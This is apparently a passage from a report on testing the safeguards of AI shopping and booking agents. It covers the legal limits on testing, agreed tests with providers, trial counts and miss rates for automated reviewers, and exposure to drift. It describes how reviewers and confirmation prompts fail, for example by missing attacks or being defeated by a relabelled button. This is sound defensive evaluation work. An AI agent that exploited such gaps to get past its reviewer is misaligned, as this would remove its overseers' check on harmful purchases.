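The leading case on whether a provider can keep agents out concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can shop on Amazon through a user's account. In October 2025, Amazon accused Perplexity of refusing to operate openly and told it to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that bars conduct while a case continues. The appeals court suspended the injunction almost at once.

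On 4 August the appeals court set the order aside. The federal law punishes whoever accesses a computer without authorisation. Smith (2026), writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explained that the user accesses Amazon's computers and the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's computer and send back instructions, but never contact Amazon directly. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

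Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that Amazon can't use computer crime laws to exclude agents that run on a shopper's own machine, but the opinion is more cautious. Smith limited it to the facts presented so far, left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

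Amazon has since invoked those terms in court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company filed an amended complaint based on contract law on 21 September. It had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before.

The ruling helps the companies that make agents more than it helps testers. It protects Perplexity because it treats the user as the one accessing the site, and a tester who runs the booking agent on a test account is the user. The court didn't decide whether users are authorised once a provider has barred their agents, though Smith wrote that Congress probably didn't mean to expose people to criminal charges for using the assistant on Amazon. The ruling might not apply in the same way to an agent whose browser runs on its developer's servers, since the developer's computers would then contact the shop directly.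 For now, the clearer risks to a tester who ignores terms barring agents are a closed account and a claim for breach of contract.

### Safe harbours for good-faith research

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for research done in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise legal protection to independent researchers who test their models and follow company rules for reporting flaws. The companies would also stop suspending these researchers' accounts. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the idea to the US Congress in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. As of February 2025, no major developer offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

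In January 2026, HackerOne, whose platform lets companies invite outsiders to look for security flaws, launched a shared framework that organisations can use to authorise good-faith testing of AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reports that the framework builds on a 2022 US Justice Department policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the federal hacking law.

These protections differ in who makes the promise and what may be tested. None of them was written for testing one's own safeguard on somebody else's service:

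| Protection | Who promises | What it covers | The booking agent's safeguards on the agency's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | AI companies | Research on their own models | Not covered, because the agency isn't the company whose model is under test |
| HackerOne's AI framework | Organisations that adopt it | Testing of their AI systems | Not covered, though the agency's own chatbot could be |
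| Justice Department policy | Federal prosecutors | Good-faith research into security flaws | Generally not covered, and no defence against a civil suit |
| IBM's policy | IBM | Harmless testing of its systems for security flaws | Not applicable, but a similar policy at the agency would generally not cover them |

The booking agent's tester wants to know whether the reviewer catches a wrong date, and a wrong date is not a flaw in the travel agency's site. IBM (2025) protects access solely to test or investigate a security flaw, so a policy with that wording would not cover most tests of this kind. Some cases are less clear. A link that deletes an account without confirmation, like the ones Google's accelerator followed, might count as a security flaw, and a tester looking for it might be protected. HackerOne advises people to ask the organisation before starting borderline research.

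### Agreed attacks on live banks

The most developed model of agreed testing on live systems comes from European finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain banks and other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing. Skilled testers study how criminals would attack the firm, then try those attacks on the systems its customers are using. Authorities choose the firms, mainly by size and importance.

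Several parties must consent to a test. The financial firm proposes which critical functions to attack, and its authority has to validate the scope. Outside suppliers that run computer systems for those functions must take part, because DORA requires the firm's contracts with them to include this obligation. If a test for one firm could disrupt a supplier's other customers, the supplier can arrange a single pooled test for several firms.

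Very few people know about the test. A small control team inside the firm manages it with test managers from the authority, but the staff who defend the firm's systems aren't told. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks so the testers can move slowly enough to avoid notice. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the attack together.

The firm assesses the risks beforehand and remains responsible for any damage. Outside testers must have suitable qualifications and insurance. The control team can suspend the attack, and the testers must remove whatever they installed. A firm normally runs a test every three years, though its authority can ask for more or fewer.

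Much of this could also work for a travel agency and the developer of a booking agent. They could agree in writing on the test accounts, the permitted purchases and a daily limit. Two or three people at the agency would know which accounts these were and could stop the test or void a ticket, while its fraud team and customer service would treat the bookings as ordinary. A pooled test could serve many agent developers and spare the agency from negotiating with each.

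A three-year interval would be too long for agent safeguards. Anthropic changed its reviewer substantially between April and August 2026, so a three-year-old result would describe a safeguard no longer in use. The developer needs a standing agreement that permits small tests every week. Under DORA, a bank must test and can oblige its suppliers to help, but nothing in DORA obliges an online shop to help the makers of its customers' agents.

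### Why a provider might agree or refuse

Mistaken purchases cost the provider money as well as the traveller. A customer whose agent bought the wrong flight may ask the bank to reverse the payment, and the seller has to answer the dispute and usually pays a fee. Amazon argued in court that Perplexity's assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product. The court considered this weak evidence of harm to Amazon, but a shop that shares Amazon's concern has a reason to want agents' safeguards tested.

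Whether the savings justify the work depends on scale. Suppose agents make 10,000 purchases a month at the travel agency, 0.5% of them are wrong, and each mistake costs the agency $40. A safeguard that stops 83% of the mistakes saves $1,660 a month, which would hardly pay an engineer to work on a sandbox for a week. With a million purchases a month, it would save $166,000. A small agency will probably prefer to offer a few registered accounts and promise to void their tickets, because this needs little new software.

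If one agency pays for tests that improve a popular AI agent, other agencies also get fewer mistaken bookings without paying.

Providers may refuse to allow testing for reasons that include load and fraud. Thieves check stolen cards by making small purchases, and a tester who buys and cancels cheap tickets all day looks much like them. If a test flag cancelled the charge but the goods still shipped, thieves would have a reason to steal the flag. Test results could also reveal which orders pass the fraud checks.

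Amazon's stated objections to Muse are mostly about how the agent behaves. Constantin reports Amazon as saying that the agent doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and scrapes account data. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. A testing agreement could address complaints like these by requiring signed requests and accounts that don't belong to real customers.

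It could do less about providers' concerns over competition. Amazon introduced its own shopping agents in 2025. Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands sell through AI agents, says Amazon wants to be the front door of the internet, not its back end (Modern Retail, 2025). Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which a better safeguard wouldn't change. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* judges that keeping agents out suits Amazon for now but that it will eventually have to let them in. Providers that earn money from a sale wherever it starts, as many hotels and airlines do, have less to lose from admitting agents.

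### When the provider knows it is a test

Cooperation can spoil a test if the provider treats test traffic differently from ordinary traffic, because the results may not hold for ordinary users. For example, a registered agent may skip the fraud checks, see an older checkout page or be left out of the experiments that the provider runs on other visitors.

How much this matters depends on what the tester is measuring. A test of the reviewer's judgement remains valid as long as neither the agent nor the reviewer can see that the purchase is a test. As with a dry run, software outside their view can add the flag after the reviewer has approved the purchase. A test of the agency's response is less reliable, because the flag changes that response.

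Reversal avoids much of that problem. The agency's systems process an unflagged booking like any other, and the few people who know about it void the ticket later. The test is nearly as secret as the bank tests, and it also shows whether the fraud checks or the confirmation email would have caught the mistake. Like other real test purchases, the booking takes up a seat for a few hours.

The tester can flag most purchases and leave a random few unflagged. If 60 unflagged purchases all end the same way as matching flagged ones, special treatment of flagged purchases probably changes the outcome in fewer than about 5% of cases, at 95% confidence. The tester has to repeat the comparison when the agency changes its checkout, since the new version may handle the flag differently.

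## Cost, coverage and the pace of drift

The six methods differ in which questions they answer, what can still go wrong, and where the money or work goes.

| Method | What the agent proposes | What the safeguard stops | What the service does | Remaining risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test account | Yes, on invented tasks | Yes, but each miss costs a purchase | Yes | Taking a seat that someone else wanted | Fares, and resetting accounts |
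| Read-only probe or dry run | No | Only limits on permissions | Partly: its pages, rules and checks | A request that changes something after all | Keeping the list of assumptions current |
| Canary task with interception | Yes, on invented tasks | Yes | Only up to the last page | A commit step that the interceptor doesn't recognise | Agent runs, and re-recording commit steps |
| Shadow mode | Yes, on real requests | False alarms well, misses poorly | Only for actions that go ahead | Little beyond that of normal use | Finding out which actions were dangerous |
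| Replay | Yes, on past requests | Yes, with planted mistakes | No | A leak of private data, or a connection that isn't really read-only | Building the simulator, then computing |
| Provider cooperation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the provider treats tests like ordinary traffic | A flag that some system ignores, or a reversal that comes too late | Negotiation, and the provider's engineering |

How often a tester can afford to use any of them depends on how many trials a test needs and what each trial costs.

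### How many dangerous proposals a test needs

Suppose the booking agent's developer wants to show that the reviewer misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous purchases. The calculation used for interceptor leaks also applies here. If the reviewer's miss rate were 1%, its chance of blocking every one of *n* independent proposals would fall below 5% when *n* reached 299. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number. The rule of three, a shortcut, gives nearly the same answer. It puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of the damage agents do to computer networks, uses this rule to plan a few hundred runs for each condition it tests. A developer who wanted separate assurance about wrong dates, wrong passengers and wrong prices would need 299 proposals for each, or 897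 in total.

The reviewer has to catch all 299. If it misses one, the developer needs a total of 473 proposals, with no second miss, to support the same claim. Even a reviewer with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. Current reviewers are far from that standard. One that misses 7%, as Anthropic's did on Apollo Research's attacks, would almost certainly miss at least one of the first hundred.

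The trials also have to be independent, and 299 runs of the same wrong-date canary are not. If the reviewer catches "14 April" because the summary page prints the date in large type, it will probably catch it again tomorrow, but those runs don't show what it would do with a wrong passenger. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so 299 runs provide no more information than one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) counts a group of perfectly correlated results as a single observation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that AI developers have reported. One from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, and one from Anthropic counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each, so neither figure can simply be used as the number of independent trials.

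Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If a tester runs each canary *m* times, the design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ* measures how alike the runs of one canary are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different canaries) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent trials they are worth.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics questions generated from templates. When 100 questions came from 100 templates, the score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When they came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The value of *ρ* was about 0.74. For coding tasks from the same software project it was typically only 0.034. Applied to 300 clean runs, made up of ten canaries run 30 times each, these values give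 very different results:

| *ρ* | Independent trials that 300 runs are worth | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.034 | 151 | 2.0% |
| 0.74 | 13 | 20% |

The limits are rough because the design effect describes the spread of an average rather than the chance of a clean record. Nobody has published a value of *ρ* for booking canaries, so the developer would need to estimate it from earlier rounds. The estimate may not need much data. For the coding tasks, Qiu predicted the typical effect to within 3% from the results of ten earlier systems, provided the tasks came from at least two projects.

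Checking whether a safeguard has broken takes far fewer trials than proving that its miss rate is low. Kaur considers a test that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the test fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without harm, when the harm occurs once in 1,000 prompts in the unsafe system and once in 2,000 in the safe one. Similarly, if a renamed button has disabled the confirmation prompt, one scripted purchase will normally reveal it. A retest can therefore be much smaller than the original test, as long as it looks for breaks that make a large difference.

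### What a round of tests costs

In *ClawBench*, running agents on live sites cost an average of $7.51 per task with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive model, and $0.64 with GLM-5. One sweep of all 153 tasks therefore costs about $1,149 with Sonnet or $98 with GLM-5. Only 9.1% of runs reached the blocked commit step, where a safeguard would have a proposal to judge, and those runs came from just 35 tasks. At that rate, collecting 299 proposals would take about 3,300 runs and cost roughly $24,800 or $2,100, and many of the proposals would come from the same tasks. A script that clicks through the booking avoids nearly all of this expense, because only the reviewer needs a model.

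Labour can cost more than running the model. People took a median of 266 seconds to complete a *ClawBench* task, so repeating all 153 by hand would take over 11 hours. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, that is about $450, more than the cost of four sweeps with GLM-5. The full cost would be higher, because someone also has to find the request that commits each action and check that the interceptor blocks it.

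Not every task needs this work each time. *WebCanvas* (2024) tracked 542 tasks on live websites for three months. Seven expired, and the recorded steps changed for another 11. Repairing each took about half as much human work as the original annotation. At the same rate, about five of *ClawBench*'s 153 tasks would expire or change each quarter. But *WebCanvas* avoided logins and irreversible actions, so its figures may not hold for checkouts.

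Other test sets have needed more repair. In *WebFovea* (2026), the stored answers to 13 of 100 live-site tasks were out of date or relied on a different definition. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found problems in roughly a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. Some had broken because an outside website or software package changed. Repairing the tasks left the ranking of agents much the same but changed individual scores noticeably. For a safeguard, a shift in scores is worse than a shift in ranking, because the developer needs to know the miss rate and not just which of two reviewers is better.

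Software can find many of the stale tasks. The maintenance procedure in *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark of personalised web agents, first replays recorded clicks on the live site without using a model. If at least three replays reach the recorded final page, the task stays in the benchmark. Otherwise a model tries the task to see whether it is still possible. A version for the booking agent would have to stop on the page before payment.

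OpenAI describes replaying recorded sessions as having a one-time infrastructure cost, after which a developer can widen the test by paying for more computing instead of writing more tasks.

Live tests also become harder to run when sites block the tester. *Back to Basics* (2026) dropped 20 of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web because nine sites blocked the researchers' network. A developer who moves from weekly to daily tests sends the travel agency seven times as many automated visits and gives it more reason to block them.

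### How long a broken safeguard goes unnoticed

Suppose a developer tests every *T* days, and each test has a probability *d* of detecting a break. A break can happen at any point between two tests, so on average the next test comes *T*/2 days later. If that test misses the break, the developer has to wait for another. Finding it takes 1/*d* tests on average, so there are 1/*d* − 1 further intervals of *T* days. The mean time before anyone notices is

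*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

If each weekly test has a chance *d* = 0.5 of detecting the drift, the mean time to detection is 10.5 days. That chance is realistic for a test with 52 fresh cases when the miss rate has doubled, as in the shadow-mode example. With about 100 cases, *d* rises to 0.8 and the mean time falls to a little over five days.

The formula assumes that every test has the same chance of finding the break. Some breaks are invisible to the canaries however often they run. An intercepted purchase can't show that the agency has stopped giving refunds, for example. Let *c* be the coverage, the share of breaks that the canaries are able to detect, and suppose that a full review every *R* days finds all the others. If the safeguard breaks *b* times a year, its exposure, the number of days a year that agents work behind a broken safeguard, is

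*b* × [*c* × *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) + (1 − *c*) × *R*/2]

The inputs in this example are invented. The agent, the reviewer and the travel agency's site together have 12 relevant changes a year, and 5% of those break a safeguard, which makes 0.6 breaks a year. The canaries run weekly, with *d* = 0.5 and 60% coverage, and only a yearly review finds the breaks they don't cover. A break lasts 0.6 × 10.5 + 0.4 × 182.5 = 79.3 days on average, so the exposure is about 48 days a year. The last column is calculated for an agent that makes 5,000 purchases a month, of which 0.5% are wrong, and a broken safeguard that stops none of the wrong ones.

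| Plan | Exposure, days a year | Wrong purchases let through in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review only | 110 | 90 |
| Weekly canaries, 60% coverage, yearly review | 48 | 39 |
| Daily canaries, 60% coverage, yearly review | 44 | 36 |
| Weekly canaries, 90% coverage, yearly review | 17 | 14 |
| Weekly canaries, 60% coverage, review every quarter | 15 | 12 |

Testing daily instead of weekly saves about three days, while raising coverage to 90% saves 31. If each round cost as much as a *ClawBench* sweep with GLM-5, weekly tests would cost $5,100 a year and prevent about $20,400 in wrong $400 fares. Switching to daily tests would cost about $30,600 a year more and prevent about $1,100 more in wrong fares. With Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, even weekly tests would cost more than the fares they prevented.

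More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of reporting a break that isn't there, weekly tests will produce two or three false alarms a year and daily tests about 18, compared with 0.6 real breaks. People who investigate that many false alarms may stop investigating carefully.

Frequency matters more than coverage when most of the exposure comes from breaks the canaries can detect. In this example, that would require tests more than 81 days apart, a detection chance below about 6%, coverage above about 95%, or a full review every month. A developer who tests only once or twice a year should therefore start by testing more often. One who already tests weekly will usually gain more from adding a new kind of canary, or from buying and cancelling a real ticket every quarter.

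### The same calculation for shutdown valves

A canary with interception is a partial test, similar to those that chemical plants and oil installations use on emergency shutdown valves. Such a valve may stay open for years before something goes wrong and it has to close. Closing it completely is the best test, but that stops the plant, so engineers also use partial-stroke tests, in which they close the valve slightly and reopen it. According to Control Engineering's *Understand partial-stroke testing*, the usual movement is 10% to 20% of the valve's travel. This can show that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close tightly enough to stop the flow.

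The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has published a worked example with invented failure rates. In HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, a valve suffers 0.016 dangerous failures a year. Partial tests can detect 0.009 of these, such as a valve that sticks open, and the other 0.007 come to light only when the plant shuts down every four years. The average probability that the valve will fail when needed is:

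| Tests | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full test every four years | 0.016 × 4/2 | 0.032 |
| The same, with partial tests every three months | 0.009 × 0.25/2 + 0.007 × 4/2 | 0.015 |
| The same, with partial tests every hour | Almost 0 + 0.007 × 4/2 | 0.014 |

This is the exposure formula with *d* = 1, because HSE assumes that a partial test always finds the failures it can detect. Quarterly tests more than halve the risk, and hourly tests reduce it only slightly further.

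HSE's example gives exact coverage because HSE invented the figures, but coverage on real valves is uncertain. Process Industry Informer's *Partial Stroke Tests* gives typical values of 40% to 90%. Kriescher, Thomas and colleagues (2025) report in *A Novel Approach to Estimating Proof Test Coverage for Emergency Shutdown Valves* that published estimates agree only moderately and are mostly based on opinion. In *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes* (Kriescher, 2025), two methods of estimating the coverage of partial tests differed by up to 22%. Kriescher's preferred method would double the usual intervals, from six months to a year for partial tests and from one year to two for full tests.

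With weekly canaries, raising coverage from 40% to 90% would reduce the booking agent's exposure from 68 days a year to 17. The developer has less evidence for estimating coverage than a valve engineer does, because few records exist of how agents' safeguards break. One way to estimate it is to list past changes that broke a safeguard, recreate each on a copy, and count how many the canaries catch. This leaves out breaks that nobody has noticed, so the estimate will probably be too high.

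HSE adds that emergencies have to be much rarer than tests, because tests are meant to find a failure before a real emergency does. If *D* is the number of emergencies a year and *T* is the longest interval between tests in years, *D* × *T* should be far below 1. A busy booking agent can't meet this condition. For the agent, an emergency is a wrong purchase, and the invented figures give 300 of them a year, or almost six between weekly tests. A broken safeguard will therefore usually let a wrong purchase through before any test finds the fault. A single traveller who books four times a year at the same error rate faces one wrong purchase in 50 years, so for that traveller even a yearly test meets the condition. But the developer is responsible for all the travellers, and so needs some way to limit the damage until a test finds the fault.

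### Whether retesting can keep pace

A sceptic could argue that no schedule of tests can keep up, because the system being tested has changed before the results are ready. For example, Anthropic's comparison of its own reviewer with OpenAI's used the versions available on 17 July 2026. When Anthropic published the results on 7 August, it warned in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before, which could change the results. AISI likewise kept relying on an old judgement about internet access after its agents had become more capable.

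Users also cause drift by changing their own settings. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of them had rules broad enough to let almost any command through. A test of the confirmation prompt with default settings would therefore have applied to fewer users each month, although no developer had changed the prompt. The automated reviewer ignores the broadest of these rules, so this kind of drift affects it less.

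The sceptic's argument gets stronger when several parts keep changing. If the agent, the reviewer and the checkout page each change once a month, a given combination lasts about ten days. If a test takes three days to run and grade, travellers would be using an untested combination about 30% of the time.

However, a developer can hold back a new agent or reviewer until it passes the tests. The comparison of the two companies' reviewers went out of date because an outsider was testing released products, but OpenAI could test its own new version before anyone used it. The delay is unavoidable only when someone else makes the change, such as when the travel agency alters its site or a model supplier updates a model without renaming it.

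Testing after each known change instead of every week also makes better use of the same number of canary runs. Weekly tests with 52 canaries use about 2,700 runs a year. Spread over 12 changes, that is 225 runs per change, which raises the chance of detecting a doubled miss rate from about 50% to about 99%, provided the canaries differ enough to count as independent. If results arrive within a day, exposure falls from 48 days to about 44, as it does with daily tests, but without the extra runs.

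When the change is a stricter reviewer, old logs can replace part of the test. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) divides logged sessions into three groups. If the new reviewer would have made the same decisions as the old one, the log already contains the outcome. If it would have stopped the session, the developer decides how to count a stop. If it would have refused an action and let the agent try again, the log doesn't contain what the agent would have done next, so the developer restores a saved copy of the session and runs it from there.

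In an experiment with agents that ran commands on an isolated computer, a log of 7,200 sessions wasn't enough to decide whether to adopt either of two such reviewers. Rerunning only the sessions with refusals led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. The log also needs to record the step at which harm occurred, not only that it occurred. Without the step, the highest level of harm that the researchers had to allow for was up to 2.5 times as high.

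The method assumes that nothing else has changed since the log was made. Zhao and colleagues warn that an undeclared change to a tool, or to a model behind a fixed name, makes the log unrepresentative. The method also needs saved states, and nobody outside the travel agency can restore its site to an earlier state. More generally, tests triggered by change miss unannounced changes unless a probe or a scripted replay happens to detect them, so regular tests on a slower schedule are still necessary.

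Tests of somebody else's service will always lag behind it, as the sceptic says. But in the example, removing almost all of that delay still leaves 44 of the 48 days' exposure, because most of the exposure comes from breaks that the canaries can't detect. Slower testing would still be far better than none.

Developers can widen coverage by testing changes to a site before they happen. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions of each of three websites, with designs from different periods of the web, and kept the tasks and data the same. Agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to the changes, and agents that read the page's text became brittle after training on a single version. A developer could make similar variants of a copied checkout page, for example with a button that reads "Book now", a one-click purchase or a price in another currency, and see which ones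 get past the reviewer or the prompt. These tests cover only the changes that someone thought to try.

### Caps, delays and holds

Some safeguards are less affected by changes to the service because they depend little on its details. If the booking agent's card has a limit of $450, the bank will refuse a larger payment regardless of how the button is labelled or which model reviews the click. A traveller who tops up the card once per trip can lose at most $450 on that trip, even if every other safeguard fails.

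A spending cap allows a $390 ticket whether it is for 14 March or 14 April, even if only one date is right. It also doesn't restrict actions that cost nothing, such as sending a message or deleting a file. A cap on total spending works less well for a large operator. With 5,000 bookings a month at $400 each, normal spending is about $66,000 a day, and a daily cap has to be higher than that. It would stop an agent that suddenly bought hundreds of extra tickets, but not one that bought a single wrong ticket each day.

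The software could show the traveller each purchase an hour before sending it, which would give them time to object. This helps only if the traveller looks, and the fare may rise or sell out in the meantime. The software also has to recognise the commit step to delay it, so a renamed button could defeat the delay just as it defeats the prompt. Keeping the card locked until the traveller unlocks it in the bank's app avoids that weakness, because payments fail while the card is locked, however the agent submits them.

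With a hold, the agent reserves the seat without buying it, and the traveller pays later or lets the reservation lapse. Of the three, holds depend most on the provider, which decides whether to offer them, how long they last and whether they are free. A developer who relies on holds has to keep checking those terms. Each abandoned reservation also keeps a seat from other travellers until it lapses.

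Fixed prohibitions can also remove the need for reviewers to decide whether the user agreed to an action, which they often get wrong. Anthropic has added a category of actions, including sending secrets to an outside destination, that its reviewer is designed never to approve, even if the user asks. The reviewer still has to recognise the action, so a rule against buying non-refundable fares would fail if the agency relabelled them "Saver".

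These limits need retesting too, but one attempt is enough to test a card limit because the bank should give the same answer every time. The tester tries to buy a refundable ticket for slightly more than the limit. If the payment goes through, the limit has failed, and the tester cancels the ticket.
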